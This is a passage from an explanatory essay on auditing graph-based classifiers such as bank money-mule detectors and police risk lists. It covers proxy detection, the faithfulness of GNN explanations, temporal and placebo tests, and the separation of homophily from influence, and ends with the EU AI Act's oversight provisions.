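The fourth test requires no access to the model. The auditor uses past decisions and correct labels to calculate the false positive rate separately for innocent people with a flagged contact and those without one. The rule in the ten-contact population gives the following result, assuming all flags are correct.

| Innocent customers | Number | Wrongly marked | False positive rate |
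|---|---|---|---|
| With a flagged contact | 67,814 | 67,814 | 100% |
| Without one | 922,186 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 990,000 | 67,814 | 6.9% |

The rule is about 93% accurate and has a false positive rate near 7%, figures that might look acceptable in a report. Yet it flags every innocent person who has a flagged contact and no other innocent person. (The accuracy is not impressive anyway, since a rule that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate.)

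Splitting by local homophily is more common in research, but broad groups would hide the problem, as they did for the rule that requires two flagged contacts. If the auditor used four equal groups, the top one would contain all but 40 of the innocent customers, so its false positive rate would be 6.8%, almost the same as the overall rate.

The number of flagged contacts also matters. A rule that requires two flagged contacts still wrongly marks every innocent person who has two or more, even though the rate among all innocent people with at least one looks much improved at 3.2%.

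The groups can differ even if the model doesn't use ties. Students who share a flat may pass on rent and bills as soon as the money arrives, and if one of them is a mule, the others have a flagged contact. A model that looked only at how fast customers send money on would wrongly flag these flatmates more often than other people. The auditor should therefore calculate the same split for a graph-blind model and see how much larger the difference is when the model is given data on ties.

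### Finding proxies inside the program

A classifier can infer deleted information during its calculations, much as Song and Palanisamy's attack does. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines a test for this that involves reading the program. A program makes proxy use of protected information if some part of its calculation produces a result that is strongly associated with that information and affects the final output. The proxy can be an intermediate result instead of an input.

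Let *U* be the result of that part and *Z* the protected information. Datta and colleagues measure the association by

$$d(U,Z)=1-\frac{H(U\mid Z)+H(Z\mid U)}{H(U,Z)}$$

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The value is 1 if each quantity determines the other, and 0 if they are independent. They measure influence as the probability that the output changes when one replaces a person's *U* with that of a random other person. The auditor sets a minimum for each.

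Suppose the protected information is whether a customer has a flagged contact, which is true of 200 customers in 1,000. A model without ties as inputs marks everyone who has received money from a newly opened account. That is 190 of the 200 and 10 of the other 800. The association is 0.69 and the influence is 0.32, so this input largely substitutes for the missing ties. Another model marks everyone who sends money on quickly, which is 50 of the 200 and 150 of the other 800. The influence is again 0.32, but the association is only 0.002.

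To count as a proxy, information must have an association with the attribute that holds in both directions. A customer's full shopping history may reveal that she is pregnant, but no one could work out that history just from knowing she is pregnant. If prediction in one direction were enough, almost any model with detailed inputs would count as using a proxy for almost everything.

Datta and colleagues also describe a case that a test of outputs would miss. A retailer infers pregnancy from purchases and advertises baby products accordingly. To hide this, it also sends the advertisements to customers who are not pregnant and who never look at advertisements. Receiving the advertisements is then uncorrelated with pregnancy, but the program still infers pregnancy. They prove that no definition of using a piece of information can satisfy four reasonable conditions at once if it is based only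 on a model's inputs and outputs. One condition is that a model that uses the information directly must count as using it. Another is that replacing the information with a perfect predictor of it must not change whether the model counts as using it.

Their algorithm checks each part of a program and lists those that exceed both minimums. A person then decides whether each use is acceptable, since a lender may have good reason to use income even if it is associated with health. On real data, the method found more proxy uses than removing the inputs associated with the protected information did. A companion paper, *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), applies the same definition to protected classes.

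The method suits decision trees and linear models, whose parts are easy to separate. It would be much harder to apply to a graph neural network such as Maganti's GraphSAGE model, which has 438,787 weights. Information about a contact may be spread over many weights, with no single part strongly associated with that information. The method also assumes that the company is not trying to evade the test and that the auditor has data on the protected information.

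### Explanations of single scores

Banks may prefer to explain individual scores rather than audit the whole model. An explanation method for graph neural networks takes one prediction and returns an importance score for each tie, or a small part of the network that is supposed to account for the result. GNNExplainer, a widely used method, searches for a small set of ties that is enough to reproduce the prediction. For Ana, it might give a high importance score to her tie with Ben and low ones to the others.

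Researchers usually check an explanation that highlights certain ties by deleting those ties and measuring how much the prediction changes, then repeating the test with only those ties kept. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) calls these two changes Fidelity⁺ and Fidelity⁻. A good explanation should have a large Fidelity⁺ and a small Fidelity⁻.

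Ana's score under the simplest graph neural network was 37.5%, the average of her own 20% and her contacts' 90% (Ben), 10% and 30%. Deleting her tie to Ben lowers her score to 20%, so the tie affects it. Keeping only that tie raises her score to 55%, so it does not reproduce the original 37.5% by itself.

The size of the effect depends on how deletion is defined, which is the subject of *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026). Averaging the remaining three figures lowers Ana's score by 17.5 points. Setting Ben's figure to zero and still dividing by four lowers it by 22.5 points, and replacing Ben with a contact who sends on 30% lowers it by 15. All three methods are reasonable, so the reported number is meaningful only if the auditor states which one they used.

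Recent evidence suggests that explanations often don't match what models compute. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) tested eight kinds of graph model on eight datasets, scoring each tie by how sensitive the model's output was to it. Deleting the highest-scoring ties consistently mattered more than deleting random ones for only a few of the models. A bank could therefore give a customer a plausible list of suspicious contacts that had little to do with the customer's score.

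Some graph neural networks produce an explanation as part of each prediction, but these explanations are not always accurate. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) found that they can depart surprisingly far from accepted standards of faithfulness, and showed that faithful explanations can be impractical to find and too large to be useful. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Azzolin and other researchers, 2026) describes constructing explanations that score well on the usual checks without explaining the model.

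The results of Shahbazi and colleagues are more encouraging. They compared the ties that GNNExplainer highlighted with the laundering patterns built into their synthetic data. Of all the ties in either set, an average of 21.4% were in both, compared with 1.0% for simpler methods. If the two sets were the same size, about 35% of the ties in each would also be in the other. This is far better than chance and could help an investigator decide where to look. But the overlap measures whether the explanation matches the crime, not whether it matches the model. If a model caught launderers by some other sign, an accurate explanation would highlight that sign and score badly.

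### Unrealistic neighbourhoods and missing labels

Swapping, rewiring and deleting ties all involve scoring people in situations that may never occur. In the ten-contact population, only 40 of the 990,000 innocent customers have three or more flagged contacts. If the auditor gives an innocent customer the contacts of a typical mule, the model must score a combination that rarely appeared in its training data. An erratic score for that combination may have no bearing on how the model treats real customers. For this reason, *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) uses deletion scores only to compare explanation methods.

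An auditor can make swaps more realistic by exchanging contacts only between people of similar age, occupation and number of ties. With closer matching, however, fewer decisions will flip because the new contacts will resemble the old ones. It is sensible to report the flip rate for both loose and close matching, so that readers can see how many flips come from unlikely combinations.

Missing labels mostly affect the fourth test. Suppose investigators have found a random half of the mules in the ten-contact population, and the rule flags anyone who has a known mule as a contact. The rule would flag about 34,400 innocent customers and about 4,000 undiscovered mules. The auditor would count both groups as false positives, but about one in ten of those flags would be correct.

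The bias is worse when investigators find mules by tracing the contacts of known mules. Mules with no known mule among their contacts then stay unlabelled. The auditor counts them as innocent people whom the rule correctly did not flag, so the rule appears to miss nobody.

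## Testing whether an association says anything about the person

Using a person's contacts to score that person may be justified. Once an auditor has shown that a bank's classifier uses Ben's conduct to score Ana, one of his contacts, the auditor still has to find out whether his conduct carries lasting information about her. The association may only reflect a temporary trend, or the bank's own choice of whom to investigate. To test this, the auditor needs data from another time, place or source.

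### Later periods

The auditor can train a model on data from one period, test it on data from a later period, then retrain it on the later data and compare the weights. A weight that shrinks towards zero or changes sign suggests a temporary pattern, like the association between type and colour in the copying model.

Montana, Nagin and colleagues ran this test on arrests in Chicago, using personal and family characteristics instead of ties (*Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, 2023). They trained models on people born between 1979 and 1988 to predict who would be arrested between ages 17 and 24, then applied them to people born in the mid-1990s. A simple model overpredicted the younger group's arrests by 89%, and one with many more inputs by 56%. The table compares some weights from the simple model with those from the same model retrained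 on the younger group.

| Characteristic | Weight, born 1979–88 | Weight, born mid-1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Low self-control | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Family poverty | 0.21 | −0.11 |
| Caregiver a first-generation immigrant | −0.50 | 0.45 |

Sex and self-control pass the test. Having an immigrant caregiver was associated with fewer arrests in the older group and more in the younger one, so it is weak evidence about a person's lasting tendencies. The reversal for poverty could be due to chance. Montana and colleagues warn that which weights shift depends on the model's other inputs, so an auditor should repeat the comparison with several versions of a model.

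The weight on contacts can change even when people choose their contacts as before. In the population of customers with ten contacts each, 30% of a flagged customer's contacts are flagged, and each flagged contact multiplies a customer's odds by about 42. If the base rate fell from 1% to 0.5% and the 30% stayed the same, the multiplier would rise to about 85, because unflagged customers would have half as many flagged contacts. The auditor should therefore compare both the weight and the percentage of flagged customers' contacts who are flagged across periods.

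A falling base rate can also make every model look bad at once. In the Bitcoin data that Maganti used, the illicit share of labelled transactions fell from 11.6% in the training period to 0.3% in the worst fortnight of the test period. All the models failed at about the same point, including those that did not pass information along ties, so the failure is weak evidence against ties in particular. That fortnight contained only three illicit transactions, too few to measure how well any model finds them.

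The later period has to stay out of training entirely. Maganti decided when to stop training each neural network by its score on the test period, which gives the network an advantage it would not have in use. *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) sets aside a middle period for such decisions and tests only on later data. According to *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics* (2026), many studies of a related dataset report high scores from splits that ignore time. With a strict split by time, that paper's random forest reached an average precision of 0.54, almost all of it from the original transaction data.

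### Separate communities

An association that lasts for years may still be an accident of one network. If copying among friends produced it, a second community with no ties to the first is as likely to show the opposite sign as the same one. The chance that ten unconnected communities would all show the same sign is one in 512. A bank with customers in ten unconnected cities could run this test, provided no national fashion or news story had reached all of them.

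Having separate networks also helps a researcher account for shared surroundings. Ogburn points out that if everyone in a network has the same surroundings, the researcher can give each network its own constant in the regression. This works for a college where everyone eats at one canteen, but not for a city where a gym closes in only one district.

Finding the same association in several communities doesn't show why contacts resemble each other, since thrill-seekers may befriend each other everywhere. A feature whose association differs between communities can still be useful, because recruiters may work through couriers in one city and students in another. The bank would then need a separate model for each city.

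### Placebo contacts

A placebo contact is someone who resembles a person's real contacts but could not have interacted with that person. The ex-wives whom Elwert and Christakis studied nearly fit this definition. An auditor can look for other placebo contacts in a bank's files. For example, if the bank treats people at the same address as contacts, a tenant who left before the customer moved in can serve as a placebo.

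Suppose 4% of customers who live with a mule are flagged, compared with 3% of customers who moved in after a mule had left and 1% of everyone else. The rate for customers who live with a mule is three percentage points higher than for everyone else, but two of those points also appear among customers who never met the mule. Those two points probably reflect the building and the kind of people who rent there, which the bank could learn from the address alone. The remaining point might be due to influence, or to flatmates choosing each other and being more alike than successive tenants. A third tenant who knew both people could also have passed the habit on.

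*Identification and Estimation of Causal Peer Effects Using Double Negative Controls* (2021) notes that earlier methods with one kind of placebo needed fairly weak assumptions to detect hidden confounding, but much stronger ones to estimate a contact's influence. One of those methods, described in *Identification of Causal Diffusion Effects Under Structural Stationarity* (2018), needs no additional people and checks whether two contacts' behaviour in the same period is still related after accounting for the past. Neither contact has had time to affect the other, so a remaining association points to confounding. The method assumes that the structure of causes stays the same from one period to the next.

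### Outcomes the institution did not produce

All these tests can go wrong if the institution that uses the score also produces the labels. In a hypothetical city of 10,000 young men, one in ten commits an offence each year, regardless of who his friends are. The police catch half of the offenders they watch and a tenth of those they don't. They name two companions in each arrest report and watch them too from the next year on. The table assumes that no one is named twice.

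| Year | Men watched | Arrests among them | Arrests among the others | Offences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 200 | 10 | 98 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 416 | 21 | 96 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 649 | 32 | 94 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 901 | 45 | 91 | 1,000 |

From the second year on, 5% of the men with a tie to someone arrested are arrested themselves, compared with 1% of the others, although both groups offend equally often. Surveillance creates new ties as well as new labels, because the police are five times as likely to record a watched man's companions. A classifier trained on one year's arrests would correctly predict the next year's, and it would also work in another city where the police behaved the same way.

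A survey asking residents whether they had been victims of crime would reveal part of the problem, because it would find about 1,000 offences every year while arrests rose by 36%. But victims often don't know who the offender was, let alone who his friends are, so the survey could not show whether watched men offend more than others. A confidential survey of the men themselves could show this, if they answered honestly.

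For a bank, the best independent evidence may be complaints from people whose stolen money went to the account. These complaints come in whether or not the bank was watching the account, but they don't cover laundering that has no victim to complain. Homicides provided similar evidence in Chicago.

Policing substantially affects arrest figures. Montana and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of their data, which found that changes in behaviour and in enforcement contributed about equally to the differences in arrests between generations. They repeated their test without drug arrests, over which officers have wide discretion, and got nearly the same results. This makes drug enforcement an unlikely explanation for the models' errors but does not rule out changes in how the police treated other offences.

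### High scores that nobody acts on

Acting on a score can make it impossible to check whether the score was right. If a bank closes Ana's account because of her score, nobody will find out whether she would have laundered money through it. The bank could instead withhold a random tenth of its high scores from its investigators and wait to see what those customers do.

The choice of whom to leave alone has to be random. The Chicago police left some people with high scores off their list, but staff had removed some of the names by judgement, so those people were not a fair sample. Leaving suspected mules alone also harms the people whose money they move. Leaving people alone is easier to justify when the alternative is an intrusive measure with no proven benefit.

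A less risky method is to examine a random sample of customers, whatever their scores. In an earlier example, the bank's files fitted two explanations. Either 20% of customers with a flagged contact and 10% of the others laundered money, or 20% of both groups did. If the bank thoroughly examined 400 random customers from each group, it would expect to find 80 launderers among those with a flagged contact under either explanation. Among the others, it would expect 40 under the first explanation and 80 under the second, and chance would move each count by only about eight.

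A rarer trait requires a larger sample. If the true rates under the first explanation were 1% and 0.5%, the bank would need to examine about 9,500 people in each group to get an equally clear answer, and most of those people would be innocent.

### Shuffling the dates

Some researchers have tried to find out whether contacts influence each other from data showing only who is connected to whom and when each person adopted something. In *Influence and Correlation in Social Networks*, Anagnostopoulos, Kumar and Mahdian (2008) reasoned that if friends adopt something only because they are alike, a person's friends help predict whether that person adopts it, but not when. An analyst can therefore test for influence by shuffling the adoption dates among the adopters. The association between friends should stay the same if it is due to similarity and change if it is due to influence.

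They measured the association by fitting

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha\ln(a+1)+\beta$$

where *p* is the probability that someone adopts in a given period, *a* is the number of that person's friends who have already adopted, and *α* is the strength of the association. If *α* is 1, having one friend who has adopted doubles the odds compared with having none. The shuffle test compares *α* before and after shuffling.

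Anagnostopoulos and colleagues applied the test to the words that about 340,000 Flickr users attached to their photos over 16 months. For almost all of the 1,700 words they studied, *α* was greater than 1, so friends clearly tended to use the same words. Shuffling the dates hardly changed *α*, and the researchers concluded that influence was an unlikely explanation.

The test assumes that each adopter's date is drawn independently from the same distribution. A latent trait that affects timing breaks this assumption. Suppose half the people are keen photographers, who start using a word in month 1 or 2, and the rest are casual photographers, who start in month 11 or 12. Each person has one friend, always of the same type, and nobody influences anybody.

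| Chance of starting in a given month | Real dates | Shuffled dates |
|---|---|---|
| Friend already uses the word | 100% | 14% |
| Friend does not | 12% | 16% |

With the real dates, anyone whose friend started first follows the next month. Shuffling matches early dates with late ones, so the association disappears and the analyst wrongly concludes that friends influence each other. Shalizi and Thomas list the Flickr study among high-quality work that latent homophily could still confound. But the study's negative result is safer than a positive one would have been, because a shared tendency to start early would have made *α* fall after shuffling.

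### Randomising the changes

In *Randomization Tests for Distinguishing Social Influence and Homophily Effects*, La Fond and Neville (2010) compare two snapshots of a network in which both ties and behaviour have changed. To look for influence, they keep the old ties, update only people's attributes, and measure how much more alike connected people have become. To look for homophily, they keep the old attributes and update only the ties.

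They then test whether random changes would have produced as large a gain. For influence, they shuffle the newly adopted attributes among the people who adopted something, so that each person makes the same number of changes but not the same ones. For homophily, they shuffle the far ends of the new ties, and do the same separately for dropped ties. They repeat this many times and call the real gain significant if it lies outside the middle 95% of the random gains.

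La Fond and Neville applied the method to 2,648 Purdue University students on Facebook, using their friendships and membership in 494 online groups in March 2008 and March 2009. They found significant homophily for 118 groups and significant influence for 32, including seven that showed both. The groups that showed influence were often political. Another belonged to a student who had lost a phone and wanted friends to post their numbers. Influence is plausible there because the members joined at a friend's request.

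In simulations with random changes, the influence test gave a false alarm 4% of the time. At that rate, about 20 of the 494 groups would show influence even if none had any, so many of the 32 groups that did may be false alarms. The homophily result is better supported, since chance would account for only about 17 of the 118 groups that showed it. The tests also miss real effects. The homophily test detected simulated homophily 57% of the time. For influence, the paper gives a detection rate of 20% in its text and 76% in a table.

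A latent trait can also make this test find influence where there was none, because swapping removes any link between old ties and new attributes, whatever caused it. One of the groups in which the test found significant influence was called "NOBAMA IN 08". Students with similar politics may already have been friends by March 2008, and each may have joined the group during that year's election campaign without prompting from the others. New memberships would then be linked to old ties, just as if friends had persuaded each other to join.

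### The order of events

In *Statistical Tests for Contagion in Observational Social Network Studies*, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2012) showed how to allow for any hidden trait that stays fixed. Suppose an analyst records whether two friends, Alice and Bob, are active (1) or inactive (0) in each of four periods. If Bob's chance of switching depends only on his current state and his fixed traits, he is equally likely to produce 0100 and 0010, because in both he starts inactive, then becomes active once, becomes inactive once and stays inactive once, in a different order.

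This is true however Bob's traits are related to Alice's. So if Alice has no influence on Bob, then among pairs in which her record is 0100, his should be 0100 as often as 0010. If 0010 is more common, so that Bob tends to be active one period after Alice, fixed traits cannot fully explain the pattern. The full method combines many such comparisons to give a lower limit on the amount of influence.

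The test found no sign of influence in a version of Shalizi and Thomas's simulation of one-sided friendships, where there was none, and detected the influence in their copying model. In a preliminary analysis of the Framingham data, Ver Steeg and Galstyan rejected, with 99% confidence, fixed traits as the sole explanation for friends' weight gains.

This is better evidence of influence than the original regressions gave, but it assumes that the rules of behaviour do not change and that no outside event affects both friends. The same study's smoking data did not fit the model even when it allowed unlimited influence, and Ver Steeg and Galstyan suggest that new smoking restrictions were the reason. Their method did not detect a similar problem for weight, but one could still exist. Pat and Lee, the students whose recent injuries took months to affect their weight, would also violate the assumption.

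### What each test can answer

A bank may want to know whether Ana will get the label, whether she has the trait, and whether changing her contacts would change her conduct.

| Test | Will she get the label? | Does she have the trait? | Would changing her contacts change her conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later periods, separate communities | Yes, while conditions stay similar | Only if the labels are sound | No |
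| Placebo contacts | No | No | Only if they are as similar to her as real contacts are |
| Independent outcomes | No | Yes, if they cover everyone equally | No |
| Random follow-up or examination | Yes | Yes, if it would reveal the trait | No |
| Shuffled dates | No | No | Only if no hidden trait affects timing |
| Randomised changes | No | No | Only if no hidden trait links old ties to new behaviour |
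| Order of events | No | No | Only if traits and rules stay fixed and no outside event intervenes |

Every positive entry in the last column depends on an assumption that the network data cannot confirm. The bank could avoid those assumptions only by running an experiment, such as closing a random half of its known mule accounts.

### Access to the graph

Few people outside an institution can run these tests, because most require the graph. Even a bank has only part of the graph. It can see that Ana paid someone at another bank, but usually doesn't know whether that bank has flagged the recipient. Researchers depend on what people have made public, as La Fond and Neville did, or on permission from whoever holds the data. Ver Steeg and Galstyan got the Framingham records through Christakis, whose conclusions they were testing.

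A tie is also information about two people. Ana may let an auditor study her payments, but Ben, whose account appears in them, has not agreed. Deleting names and sensitive attributes gives limited protection, since Song and Palanisamy were able to infer deleted attributes from the rest of a network. Some of the best tests need still more data. To find placebo contacts, an auditor may have to look up former tenants who have no connection with the customer.

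The institution could reduce the conflict by running the auditor's program itself and releasing only totals. Ver Steeg and Galstyan published how often each combination of friends' records occurred in the Framingham data, so that readers could check their result without seeing the network. With four yes-or-no entries for each of two friends, there are only 256 combinations. An auditor would still have to merge very small counts because they might identify someone.

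The European Union's AI Act will give public authorities more access to some of these systems. The uses it classifies as high-risk include police systems that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, which would cover a list like Chicago's, and some that assess the risk of offending. They also include credit scoring, but the Act exempts the detection of financial fraud, so a bank's money-mule classifier may not count as high-risk.

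Providers of high-risk systems will have to use relevant and sufficiently representative data, examine it for bias, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and monitor how the system performs in use. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs become later inputs. Authorities will be able to demand the documentation and the data used for training and testing, but the Act does not give independent researchers or the people scored the same access.

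These duties fall short of the tests described here. The duty to monitor performance comes closest to a test on later periods, but a police force in the hypothetical city could report excellent results because each year's arrests would confirm the scores. Its value as a test will depend largely on whether authorities ask for outcome data that the police did not produce.

They will have to wait to use these powers because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A police force or company could prepare now by saving its current scores before it acts on them, because no one can test the predictions later without a record of them.
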